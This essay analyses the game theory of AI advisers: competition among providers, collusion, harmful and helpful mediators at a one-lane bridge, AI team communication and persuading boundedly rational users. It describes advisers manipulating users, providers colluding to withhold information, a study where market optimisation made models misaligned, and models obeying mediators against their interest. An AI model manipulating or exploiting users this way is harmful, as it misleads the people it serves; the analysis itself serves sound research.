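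Collina and colleagues also bound the number of rounds needed to reach such estimates, assuming, roughly, that the user's information and the provider's overlap. For two actions and a 10 per cent chance of failure, their formula requires 60 trillion rounds to guarantee estimates within 0.1. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

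### What the experiments test

Most of the experiments by Collina and colleagues test whether the convex hull contains a good match for the user. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini judged 1,000 cases under a prompt to answer like an ordinary person, and these answers served as the user's payoffs. The same model under 100 reworded prompts represented the providers. The best weighted combination of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single provider. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the user's payoffs were average human ratings, and the reduction was about 71 per cent, or 75 per cent when the weights didn't have to add up to 1. The improvement on MovieLens depended on the choice of weights, since a simple average did worse than the best single provider.

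One test compared nine language models with real people's survey answers from the OpinionQA dataset. Across four surveys, with 50 randomly chosen respondents each, the best combination of models with non-negative weights matched people's answers better than the best single model did.

These results make the condition more plausible, but they measure average error, whereas the theorem uses the largest error over all actions and facts. A combination can match the user well on most questions but badly on the one where a provider has most to gain. The experiments also use a model's answers to represent its maker's payoffs, and the two may differ. A company's model may give the same opinions on films as a customer would, while the company profits from the customer's subscription.

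The researchers then simulated the version where the user picks one provider, with up to six providers whose payoffs came from tables. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, and it was usually higher. Adding a second provider often brought a large gain. The simulations confirm the theorem's arithmetic and suggest that the bound is often pessimistic. However, the simulated providers responded perfectly to each other, and it remains untested whether AI companies do so.

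### When every provider wants the same thing

Averaging cannot remove a bias that all advisers share. If every adviser earns 1 from any sale, then however many advisers there are, every weighted average of their payoffs from a sale is also 1, whether the product is good or bad. The user gets +1 from a good product and -1 from a bad one, so ε is at least 1 and the guarantee is no better than 0.3 - 2 = -1.7.

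Competition does help if only the adviser the user picks earns the commission. Each adviser can then win the user by being slightly more honest than its rival, until both are fully honest and the user gets 0.3. This depends on users choosing the adviser whose rule serves them best. If they choose the most persuasive one, competition can give both advisers the same bias. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) presents experiments in which optimising language models for market success made them misaligned.

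Collina and colleagues offer a more hopeful argument about providers that try to build an aligned system but make random errors. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel. But even with only two actions and two possible states of the world, by their formula it takes 254 providers to be 95 per cent sure that ε is at most 0.1.

Independence is also doubtful. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. But models can share mistakes without sharing motives. If all models lack the same fact, a perfectly aligned one would lack it too, so V falls but ε need not rise.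 Evidence about leanings is more relevant to motives. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models lean the same way across a range of opinion topics, though less strongly when they come from different families.

### One rule for everyone, or one for each user

A provider with many users may want to inform some and not others. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers and two users, who abstain unless they learn the facts. Take a version in which provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 acts correctly and 2/3 if user 2 abstains, and provider 2 gets the same payoffs with the users swapped. If each provider must use one rule for everyone, informing one user informs both. Both providers get 2/3 if neither says anything, and a provider that informs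 the users gets at most 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium.

If the providers can personalise, each one tells the facts to the user whom it wants to act. Both users therefore learn the facts, and the providers get only 1/3 each. Personalisation helped a lone adviser take away its users' only gain, but here it forces competing providers to give users the information they need. The general result assumes that each provider's payoff splits into a separate part for each user, and that each user's payoff is close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern them.

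Users are protected even under a single public rule if providers can reveal everything they know and each provider's payoff is itself close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs. This stricter condition on payoffs fitted the survey data about 40 per cent worse, and one new user with different interests can break the guarantee for everyone else.

### Hidden rules and collusion

The proof assumes that the user notices when a provider switches to a better rule. If the doctor cannot see the rules and expects uninformative advice from both advisers, adviser B gains nothing by becoming honest, so uninformative advice remains an equilibrium. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that language models usually cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify, and so treats their advice as cheap talk. Collina and colleagues accept that cheap talk may become the better model as AI agents remember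 more between conversations.

If the doctor could check the advisers' claims, this problem would be solved without any commitment. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) recount a result by Milgrom and Roberts: all the facts are revealed if senders can prove what they say and, whatever the facts are, at least one sender wants them known. Here, adviser A wants to prove it when a patient needs A, and adviser B wants to prove it when a patient needs B.

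Providers may also agree not to compete. With equal commissions, even a cartel would inform the doctor, because the advisers' joint payoff rises and falls with the doctor's. But suppose adviser A's commission is 5 and B's is still 2. Competition still informs the doctor, because the convex-hull condition holds exactly, with weights of 2/7 and 5/7. However, the advisers' total payoff is now 6.2 if they stay silent and 5.8 if they tell the truth, so A can pay B between 1.2 and 1.6 to stay quiet, and both gain at the patients' expense.

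Payments may not even be necessary. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) shows that competing providers of AI guidance can sustain many cooperative outcomes when they interact repeatedly. Each of the two personalising providers above would prefer that both stay silent, and the threat of future disclosure could be enough to keep them silent.

### What each provider is able to reveal

The convex-hull condition concerns what providers want, whereas Gentzkow and Kamenica study what each sender can disclose. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that works well for a given consumer with probability 0.2. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if it probably works well. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works or reveal nothing. Each sells to 25 per cent of consumers if neither reveals anything, and to 34 per cent if both do.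 But a company that reveals alone sells to 20 per cent, while its rival sells to 40 per cent. The competing companies therefore both stay silent, whereas a cartel would inform consumers.

If each company could also test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. The general condition is that each sender, whatever the others disclose, can produce alone any more informative outcome that the group could produce together. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the cartel's outcome never to be more informative than a competitive one, whatever the senders want. Collina and colleagues avoid the problem in their original model by giving all providers the same information. Their follow-up lets information differ, but its benchmark is an aligned provider that knows only what every provider knows, which may be nothing if each company knows only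 about its own drug.

The condition holds when senders can choose any signal. For this case, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, show that an outcome is an equilibrium if, at every belief it produces, no sender would gain by revealing more. In the adviser example, the seller wouldn't gain by revealing more if the user is certain that the product is bad, or thinks it at least 50 per cent likely to be good. An adviser that benefits when the user doesn't buy wouldn't gain if the user thinks the product less than 50 per cent likely to be good, or is certain that it is good. Both advisers are in this position only when the user is certain that the product is good or certain that it is bad, so the user learns everything. Neither adviser cares about quality, so no average of their payoffs resembles the user's. The convex-hull condition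 is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and opposed interests can protect a user even where the condition fails.

People respond to competition too, though less than the theory predicts. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared a single sender with two competing senders who disclosed information in turn. Together, the two senders revealed more than the single sender did, but much less than all the information.

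### Can providers find the equilibrium?

Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that computing one sender's best response to the others is NP-hard, even with two senders, when there are many states and actions. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. Researchers don't expect any algorithm to solve all such problems quickly, so real providers may never reach an equilibrium.

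This weakens the theorem less than it seems to, because the proof uses only the fact that no provider would gain by switching to the user-optimal rule. That can be true even if providers haven't found their best responses, and the rule may be as simple as revealing everything.

The greater risk is that providers never consider such a large change. A company that adjusts its model in small steps can stop where no small step helps, even though full honesty would give it a higher payoff. Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to search for such local equilibria in 1,250 randomly generated games. The equilibria they found typically gave every sender a higher payoff than full disclosure would, so the receiver was not always taking the best action. These games were not designed to meet the convex-hull condition, so the results don't contradict the theorem.

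## When does an AI that advises many people act as a shared signal?

In the adviser example, what other people buy does not affect the user. But drivers on the same road, or people with savings in the same bank, do well or badly depending on what the others do. If they consult the same AI, its answers can link their actions, which gives it an influence over the group that it would not have over any one of them alone.

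Correlated equilibrium describes this influence. In Aumann's first version, from 1974, players act on private information about a random draw, without receiving recommendations. As Duffy and Feltovich (2010) recount in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, a chance device draws X, Y or Z with equal probability. The first player learns only whether it drew X, and the second only whether it drew Z. Each acts boldly on their own letter and cautiously otherwise, so they are never bold at the same time. Aumann notes that this version is equivalent, for practical purposes, to his 1987 version, in which players receive recommended actions. Roger Myerson later attributed the recommendations to a mediator, "a person or machine that can help the players communicate".

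The mediator can influence several users without knowing anything about the world that they don't, because each user can infer from their recommendation what the others are likely to do. With only one user, it would have no influence, because that user would follow its advice only when it matched what they already wanted to do. Persuasion works differently, by changing what a user believes about the facts.

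### Two drivers and two mediators

Suppose two cars approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each driver can yield or push on. The payoffs are those of Aumann's game of chicken. If both drivers yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, they crash and each gets 0.

Without a mediator, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always pushes on and the other always yields, for a total payoff of 9. In the third, each driver independently yields with probability 2/3. Yielding then gives an average payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4⅔, and pushing on gives 7 × 2/3, which is also 4⅔. In this equilibrium, the drivers crash one time in nine.

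A well-meaning mediator can raise each player's average payoff to 5.25, compared with 5 under Aumann's pattern of recommendations. The table compares this mediator's pattern with a harmful mediator's.

| | Helpful mediator | Harmful mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only driver 1 pushes on | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Only driver 2 pushes on | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Both push on | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average payoff for each driver | 5.25 | 3.6 |

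The drivers know the pattern, but each hears only their own recommendation. Both drivers face the same choices, so we check two obedience constraints for each mediator.

- **Helpful, "yield":** the other driver yields with probability 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. Obeying and disobeying both bring 4⅔.
- **Helpful, "push on":** the other driver is sure to yield. Obeying brings 7 and disobeying 6.
- **Harmful, "yield":** the other driver is sure to push on. Obeying brings 2 and disobeying 0.
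- **Harmful, "push on":** the other driver yields with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Obeying and disobeying both bring 4⅔.

All the constraints hold, so both drivers are willing to obey either mediator. The harmful mediator would not need a tie between obeying and disobeying. If it cut the probability of a crash to 0.18 and raised the probabilities of the other two outcomes to 0.41 each, obeying would be strictly better after either recommendation, and each driver would still get only 3.69.

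The harmful mediator leaves the drivers with a total payoff of 7.2, less than in any Nash equilibrium. The fact that users willingly follow advice is therefore not evidence that they benefit from it. A mediator that earned money from collisions would choose this pattern, because no pattern that rational drivers obey produces more crashes. This is manipulation in the broad sense, even though the drivers reason perfectly and nobody has told them anything false.

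A single user who knows a persuader's rule can expect to do at least as well with the advice as without it, provided everything else stays the same. This still holds for each driver using the harmful mediator. If one driver ignores the mediator while the other keeps obeying it, the other yields 40 per cent of the time. The first driver then gets 3.6 by always yielding and 2.8 by always pushing on, so a driver who leaves alone gains nothing. If both left and played the independent equilibrium, each would get 4⅔. The drivers' continued use of the mediator is therefore no better evidence that it benefits them than their obedience is.

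Both mediators depend on each driver hearing only their own recommendation. If each driver could hear both, each would yield when both were told to push on, and push on when both were told to yield. The drivers would follow only recommendations that form a Nash equilibrium, and their total would stay between 9 and 9⅓. Making the recommendations public therefore rules out both the harmful mediator and the helpful one.

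### What an outsider can work out

A regulator usually doesn't know what an AI tells each of its users, but can still use Bayes correlated equilibrium to reason about the outcome. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, start from the information players are known to have and ask what could happen if the players might also receive other signals. The answer is a set of possible patterns linking the facts, the players' own information and their actions. A pattern belongs to the set if every player's action is a best response, given that player's own information and whatever the action itself reveals.

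As with a single user, we can treat every message as a recommendation to take the action it leads the user to take. Each possible information policy then becomes a pattern of recommendations that satisfies the obedience constraints. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) distinguish two uses of this method. In the literal use, somebody actually chooses what people learn. The regulator needs the metaphorical use, in which the designer is only a device for finding the limits of what can happen.

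At the bridge there are no hidden facts, so the set is the same as Aumann's. Whatever a navigation assistant tells the two drivers, if they respond correctly, their average payoff lies between 3.6 and 5.25 and they crash at most 20 per cent of the time. Nash play produces crashes on at most 11 per cent of encounters, even with a changing mix of equilibria, so if the regulator observes a rate of 15 per cent, something must be linking the drivers' choices. A rate of 30 per cent would mean that some drivers have wrong beliefs or choose badly.

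When some facts are hidden, what users already know limits what an AI can do. In one of Bergemann and Morris's examples, a bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who stays gains y if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it isn't, while one who withdraws gets 0. An adviser wants as few withdrawals as possible. If y is 0.9 and the depositor knows nothing else, the adviser can get the depositor to stay whenever the bank is solvent and limit withdrawals to 10 per cent of the time when it is insolvent. If the depositor also has a private signal that is right with probability q, the withdrawal rate from an insolvent bank must be at least q(1 + y) - y, provided this is more than 10 per cent. This minimum is 43 per cent when q is 0.7 and 67 per cent when q is 0.825.

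These figures assume that the adviser knows the depositor's signal. If it has to ask the depositor, it can achieve less. Bergemann and Morris prove that giving players more information always shrinks the set of outcomes a designer can achieve, even with many players. A second source of information therefore protects users even if the regulator never learns what the AI tells them.

Many depositors would also face a coordination problem, since each has more reason to withdraw if others do. Bergemann and Morris find, in their two-player version, that a designer acting in the players' interest should use public signals when one player's action makes the same action more attractive to the other, as in a bank run, and private signals when it makes that action less attractive, as at the bridge.

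However, the method assumes that when several equilibria are possible, the players settle on the one the designer wants. Drivers who expect each other to ignore a mediator have no reason to listen to it, so ignoring it is always an equilibrium too. Experiments are needed to find out whether people follow the mediator's advice.

### Do people follow the mediator?

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested a helpful mediator on a game like the one at the bridge. Each player got 39 if both yielded and 3 if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 9 and the other got 48. The mediator recommended each one-sided outcome with probability 0.375 and mutual yielding with probability 0.25. If both players had always followed the recommendations, each would have earned 31.1 on average, compared with 21 in the independent equilibrium. According to Duffy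 and Feltovich, players followed about 80 per cent of recommendations in the main version and earned an amount between these two figures.

Much of the disobedience seems to come from doubt that the other player will follow the recommendations. People followed the recommendations when they played against robots that always obeyed, even if another person received the robot's earnings. Concern for another person's payoff therefore can't explain why people disobeyed when they played against humans.

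The payoffs make this doubt reasonable. A player told to "yield" would expect 21 from either action if the other player were certain to obey. If the other player obeyed each kind of recommendation only 80 per cent of the time, pushing on would be better by 0.6, which gives a careful player a reason to disobey. People may therefore follow an AI's recommendations more readily when they expect to meet other people's AI agents, if those agents carry out recommendations automatically.

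Duffy and Feltovich also tested a harmful mediator, with the same probabilities as the one in the table above. Their 192 participants, mostly students, played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, and changed partners between rounds. Each player got 7 if both yielded and 0 if they crashed. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Each group of participants faced one of four mediators, knew its probabilities, and was told that following the recommendations was optional.

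| Mediator | Do the obedience constraints hold? | Recommendations followed | Expected if players ignored them | Average payoff | Payoff under full obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful: each crash-free outcome with probability 1/3 | Yes | 73% | 53% | 5.44 | 6.33 |
| Coin toss between the one-sided outcomes | Yes | 67% | 50% | 5.65 | 6 |
| Harmful: one-sided outcomes 0.4 each, crash 0.2 | Yes | 54% | 48% | 5.18 | 4.8 |
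| Tempting: both yield 0.8, one-sided outcomes 0.1 each | No | 60% | 58% | 5.35 | 6.8 |

Players largely ignored both the harmful mediator and the tempting one. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if these satisfy the obedience constraints and improve on the Nash equilibria. The theory predicts the first condition but not the second. The average payoff in rounds without recommendations was 5.39, so the harmful mediator lowered payoffs by about 0.2 points a round. Payoffs did not differ significantly between the four mediators. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* allows partial obedience by letting each constraint fail by a limited amount.

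This is good news about harmful mediators, but the experiment's conditions were unusually favourable. Participants read the exact probabilities, took a quiz on the rules, and saw after every round what the mediator had recommended to the other player. Someone using a navigation app gets none of this and may assume its advice is meant to help.

*On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) reviews later experiments. In one, by Anbarcı and colleagues, people followed recommendations more often when these treated the two sides more equally. In another, by Georgalos and colleagues, participants could commit to following a device's recommendation before hearing it. Only a small and shrinking share did so, although both sides would have gained if everyone had. Handing a decision over to an AI agent is more like this advance commitment than like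 taking advice case by case.

### AI mediators and AI in teams

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose mediators for when companies decide what kind of AI agents to deploy. In one of their examples, two companies choose whether their negotiating agents will communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, these payoffs are reversed. If their choices differ, each gets -2. If they randomise independently, as in the symmetric equilibrium, each gets 0.92 on average. A mediator that tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both raises this average to 4, and neither company gains by disobeying.

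Another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples shows a limit of this kind of mediator. Each company has one design that is best for it whatever the other chooses, and when both choose that design, each gets a payoff of 3.90. A different pair of designs would give them 3.91 and 4.23, but no recommendation can get them to choose it, because a company won't follow advice to choose a design that is worse for it in every case. Madmon and Tennenholtz turn to other tools, such as banning a design feature. The ban raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but slightly lowers the second company's, from 3.90 to 3.85.

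This limit doesn't seem to hold for language models. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each based on a simple two-player game. One test added text to the prompt describing a trusted mediator that gives private, linked recommendations. Across six models, the share of choices that maximised the players' total payoff rose from 62 to 93 per cent, the largest improvement from any of the five methods tested.

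However, 490 of the scenarios were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. To reach 93 per cent, the models must have cooperated in more than three quarters of these dilemmas, even if they chose perfectly everywhere else. No correlated equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma involves any cooperation, so self-interest cannot explain this obedience. Duffy and Feltovich's students ignored a mediator whose advice was against their interest, whereas these models apparently followed such advice. That helps when the mediator means well, but it could also let a mediator with bad intentions exploit groups of AI agents.

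The same experiments show why the mediator at the bridge should speak to each driver privately. In the chicken scenarios, Cobben and colleagues also let the models exchange messages or make agreements. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. The crash rate rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and to 38 per cent with agreements.

AI mediators in the everyday sense help people reach a deal through open conversation rather than private recommendations. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people to play a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. In some disputes, either GPT-5 or an untrained person could step in as mediator, and in others there was no mediator. The mediators knew what each side cared about most. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly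 more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. Weaker evidence suggested that it also helped the two sides find joint gains when their priorities differed. Because the mediation took place in open conversation, the results provide little evidence about whether people would obey private recommendations. The study also doesn't show how well the AI would mediate between two angry people, since an AI played the buyer in every dispute.

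An AI that passes messages within a team comes closer to Bergemann and Morris's designer. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two regional managers who want to adapt to local conditions while staying coordinated with each other. Each also wants a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. The firm's AI has an overall forecast and gives both managers some information about it. It then collects their reports and forwards them unchanged before the managers act.

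What the AI reveals affects what the managers are willing to say. If the forecast is high enough, a manager who wants a moderate response gains by claiming to want a strong one, because the claim shifts the colleague's action. Managers' claims about their preferences then stop being credible. When coordination matters little, the firm may therefore do best by blurring the forecast. When it matters a lot, the firm prefers to reveal the full forecast and have the managers exchange only facts, because managers who know each other's preferences will accommodate goals that the firm doesn't share.

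When coordination matters little, the firm's best policy can leave both managers worse off than if they had talked directly without any forecast. The managers reason perfectly and know the policy, but this doesn't protect them as a group, just as it didn't protect the drivers at the bridge. Sinchaisri and Wang add a condition that both managers must prefer the AI to direct conversation. This can force the firm to make the forecast even less precise, which keeps the managers' claims credible in more cases. The same condition would rule out the harmful mediator at the bridge, because each driver gets 3.6 with it and could get 4⅔ if neither used it.

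### When nobody intended the link

All these mediators coordinate people on purpose. A general-purpose assistant can also link its users' actions by accident, because it gives similar answers to similar questions. Suppose both drivers ask the same assistant what to do, and each hears "push on" a third of the time. The outcome depends on how the two answers are related.

| Relation between the two answers | Crashes | Average payoff for each driver |
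|---|---|---|
| Never "push on" to both | 0% | 5 |
| Independent | 11% | 4.67 |
| Always the same | 33% | 4 |

An auditor who read the conversations one at a time would see no difference between these cases. To find the problem, the auditor would have to compare what the assistant told people who were about to meet.

Identical answers are not a correlated equilibrium here, because a driver who understood the pattern would do the opposite of what the assistant advised. A driver told to push on would know that the oncoming car would not stop, and would yield, while a driver told to yield would push on. Aumann proved that rational players always end up in a correlated equilibrium, even without a mediator, if they share the same prior beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. Drivers who don't realise that they are using the same assistant don't meet this condition, because they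 misjudge what their own advice implies about the other car. They will therefore follow identical advice only as long as they don't notice the pattern.

Larger groups face the same problem. Suppose 1,000 commuters choose between two equal roads, and a trip takes 20 minutes plus 2 minutes for every 100 cars on the road. If they split evenly, everyone takes 30 minutes. If 400 of them ask an assistant that always recommends the first road, and the other 600 split evenly, the first road takes 34 minutes and the second takes 26. The assistant's users then average 34 minutes, while everyone else averages 30. If the assistant sent half its users each way, both roads would take 30 minutes and nobody could get a faster trip by ignoring its advice. This would be deliberate mediation, which requires the assistant to take account of what it is telling other people.

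In games where people want to match each other, identical answers help, and people have good reason to keep following them. The two companies choosing a format would benefit from asking the same model which one to use. Cobben and colleagues found this kind of agreement when two copies of a model had to pick the same option without communicating. With the payoffs stated, the copies matched 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. The rate fell by about 10 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the order of the options, so some of the agreement came from both copies favouring the same position in the list.

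People can also correlate their actions without an adviser. Friedman and colleagues had pairs play a game repeatedly without knowing each other's payoffs. In a game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each player 100, average play came close to a correlated equilibrium that gives 150. The players' actions became correlated through their shared history, as each reacted to regret about past choices.

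An assistant that treats every conversation separately can easily give two drivers the same answer, but it can reliably give them opposite answers only if their questions differ, for example in which direction each is driving. If it follows the convention that drivers yield to cars travelling uphill, it tells the driver going downhill to yield and the one going uphill to push on, without knowing about the other conversation. Both drivers then have a strict incentive to obey, and they never crash. If each is equally likely to be the one going uphill, each averages 4.5, a little less than in the independent equilibrium and 0.75 less than a mediator could give them by coordinating its answers.

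## What changes when the user reasons imperfectly?

A perfect reasoner draws the right conclusion from every message and then makes the best choice. Economists call people who fall short of this boundedly rational, but the term covers mistakes with opposite effects.

In the adviser example, a credulous user believes whatever the adviser says. The adviser calls every product good and the user buys them all, so the adviser gets 1 and the user gets -0.4. A different user might understand the adviser's reporting rule but choose noisily, as in quantal response with λ = 5. Against a committed adviser, this user gets about 0.13 and the adviser gets about 0.38. If the user reasoned perfectly, the user would get 0 and the adviser would get 0.6.

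### Why noise improves the advice

At belief μ, buying has an expected payoff of 2μ - 1, so the noisy user buys with probability P(μ) = 1/(1 + exp(-λ(2μ - 1))). At λ = 5, this probability is 99.3 per cent when the user is sure the product is good, 50 per cent at a belief of one half, and 0.7 per cent when the user is sure it is bad. The adviser's best rule for a perfect reasoner leaves the belief at one half after a recommendation, so the noisy user buys only half of the recommended products. The adviser gets 0.30, exactly the same as from honesty, and can do better by making its recommendations more convincing.

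The concave envelope again gives the best rule. The adviser's payoff P(μ) is now an S-shaped curve, and the envelope starts with a straight line from the point at μ = 0 that just touches the curve at some belief m. There the line and the curve have the same slope, so

P(m) - P(0) = m × 2λP(m)(1 - P(m)).

For λ = 5 the solution is m = 0.676. Beliefs must average 0.3, so the adviser recommends 0.3/0.676, or 44.4 per cent, of all products. These are all the good ones and about one in five of the bad ones, compared with three in seven for a perfect reasoner. The user buys 85.3 per cent of recommended products and 0.7 per cent of the others, which gives

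- adviser: 0.444 × 0.853 + 0.556 × 0.007 ≈ 0.38
- user: 0.444 × 0.853 × (2 × 0.676 - 1) - 0.556 × 0.007 ≈ 0.13.

The same calculation works for other values of λ.

| Precision λ | Recommended products that are good | Adviser | User | User without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 0.41 | -0.04 | -0.16 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.38 | 0.13 | -0.05 |
| 20 | 58% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Perfect reasoner | 50% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

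Feng, Ho and Tang (2022) prove in *Rationality-Robust Information Design* that the pattern in the second column holds whenever there are two actions and the sender always wants the same one. The best rule then reveals more to a less precise user. The user's payoff follows no such pattern, because a very noisy user wastes much of the extra information.

The errors themselves never help. A perfect reasoner who received the advice meant for the λ = 5 user would get 0.16, so noise lowers that user's payoff by 0.03. The gain comes from the adviser's response to the noise, and it depends on commitment. Without commitment, the adviser's messages again carry no useful information. The noisy user then buys 12 per cent of products more or less at random and gets -0.05, while a perfect reasoner gets 0 from the same adviser.

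The gain also depends on the adviser not knowing when the user will err. Feng and colleagues point out that persuading one noisy user is equivalent to using a single public message to persuade a crowd of precise users with different tastes. So if the apparent noise is really variation between people, personalising the message can remove the gain, as it did with the cautious and ordinary users.

With more than two levels of quality, Feng and colleagues find that the best rule gives all the better products the same recommendation and reveals the quality of each of the rest. Revealing the quality of the rejected products doesn't help the adviser against a perfect reasoner. But a noisy user sometimes chooses a product that is nearly good enough, so the adviser benefits from distinguishing those products from much worse ones. An adviser that uses this kind of rule without knowing λ still gets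 at least half the payoff it could get if it knew λ. That guarantee no longer holds when the adviser's payoff also depends on quality, for instance because bad products carry a higher commission.

### Users who are almost right

Quantal response is one of many theories of error. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, avoid choosing among them by allowing any action whose expected payoff is within γ of the best one. In the adviser example with γ = 0.1, a cautious user might refuse to buy below a belief of 55 per cent, while a hasty one might buy at 45 per cent. The adviser sells 55 per cent of products to the first and 67 per cent to the second, not far from the usual 60, but the cautious user gains 0.05 on average from the advice while the hasty one loses 0.07.

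Chen and Lin prove that the sender's best payoff stays within γ/(p_min Δ) of its value against a perfect reasoner, where p_min is the probability of the least likely state and Δ is the smallest loss from choosing a wrong action when the state is known. To guard against the receiver's errors, the sender occasionally replaces its usual message with the honest recommendation. This makes every recommendation strictly worth following and lowers the sender's payoff only slightly. The proof requires each action to be the single best one in some state. Without this condition, the result can fail. In one of their examples, the receiver never strictly prefers the action the sender wants, and even the slightest error can reduce the sender's payoff from 0.5 to 0.

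The theorem also requires γ to be below p_min Δ, which is 0.3 in the adviser example. A credulous user, who buys at a true belief of 0.3, gives up 0.4, which is above that limit. Chen and Lin treat quantal response as a special case, but by their formula λ = 5 corresponds to a γ of 0.46, which is also too high. The theorem therefore applies only to users who are nearly right, which excludes many of those who most need protection.

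Later work has mostly extended this approach. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends the bounds to Stackelberg games and contracts, and uses them to study users who adapt over time. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) has the sender plan for whichever near-best response hurts the sender most. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) studies a sender who is unsure what the receiver wants. Chen and Lin's bounds concern the sender's payoff, so an adviser can be "robust" in this literature's sense even if its users lose money, as long as its sales hold up.

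People may also choose well but update their beliefs badly. Cheng and colleagues use Grether's formula, in which the belief in state θ after message m is proportional to σ(m|θ)^β p(θ)^α. Bayes's rule is the case α = β = 1. If α is one half, the user neglects base rates, and a committed adviser who knows this sells 76 per cent of products and leaves the user with a payoff of -0.16. If β is one half instead, the user reads too little into each message. The adviser then has to offer stronger evidence, sells only 43 per cent, and leaves the user with 0.17. Cheng and colleagues cite a theorem by de Clippel and Zhang that no two rules in a broad class of updating rules can be ranked across all persuasion problems.

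An AI can learn to distinguish users who update their beliefs in different ways. When Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade simulated users with varied updating rules, the models shifted beliefs 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models trained only on Bayesian users. More realistic simulated users are useful for safety tests, but training on them can also make a model more persuasive.

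### Too few steps, or a missing inference

In level-k reasoning, a level-k player chooses the best response (BR) to a level-(k-1) player's strategy, so s_k = BR(s_{k-1}). Suppose a level-0 adviser reports honestly. A level-1 user believes the adviser, and so behaves like the credulous user. A level-2 adviser exploits that belief by calling everything good. A level-3 user expects this and never buys.

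Two more steps of reasoning raise the user's payoff from -0.4 to 0 when the adviser is at level 2, but lower it from 0.3 to 0 when the adviser is honest. The user benefits from being one step ahead of the adviser they face, but someone with a new assistant may not know what kind of adviser it is. The analyst has a similar problem, since the prediction depends on an assumption about level 0 that the theory doesn't supply.

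Cursed equilibrium puts the mistake elsewhere. In the concept that Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, introduced, people correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how closely those actions depend on what the others know. Applied to messages, a cursed user acts as if the AI sent message m in state θ with probability

(1 - χ)σ(m|θ) + χσ̄(m),

where σ̄(m) is how often the AI sends m overall. At χ = 0 the user is a correct Bayesian, and at χ = 1 messages seem to reveal nothing. In the adviser example, the user's belief after a message is 1 - χ times the correct belief plus χ times 0.3. If χ is one half, a recommended product must be good 70 per cent of the time before the user will buy, and the user gets 0.17. The payoff rises to the full 0.3 at χ = 5/7, where only complete honesty makes a sale. Above that the user never buys.

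Cursedness probably doesn't describe users reading a recommendation well, so these figures, which make cursed users look hard to fool, may not apply to them. Eyster and Rabin themselves suspected that people are more likely to ignore what an action reveals when they haven't yet seen the action. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) builds this into the theory. Its players learn from actions they observe but neglect what hypothetical actions would reveal.

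When users have to move first, as in a negotiation with an AI sales agent, they must reason about actions the AI hasn't taken yet. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) discusses a laboratory game of this kind. A seller knows that a company is worth v to them. It is worth 1.5v to the buyer, who makes a single offer without knowing v. Suppose v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An offer of b succeeds only if v is below b, so a company bought at that price is worth 0.75b to the buyer on average, and every positive offer loses money on average. A fully cursed buyer expects the company to be worth 75 whether or not the seller accepts, and maximises (b/100)(75 - b) by offering 37.5. The seller accepts three in eight of these offers, and the buyer loses an average of 9.4 on each accepted offer. The seller can exploit the buyer this way without saying anything beyond accepting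 the offer.

In Holt and Sherman's version of the experiment, a computer with a known strategy played the seller. Holt and Sherman could get people to offer too much or too little by changing the range of values, and Cohen and Li find that cursed reasoning predicts the direction of the error.

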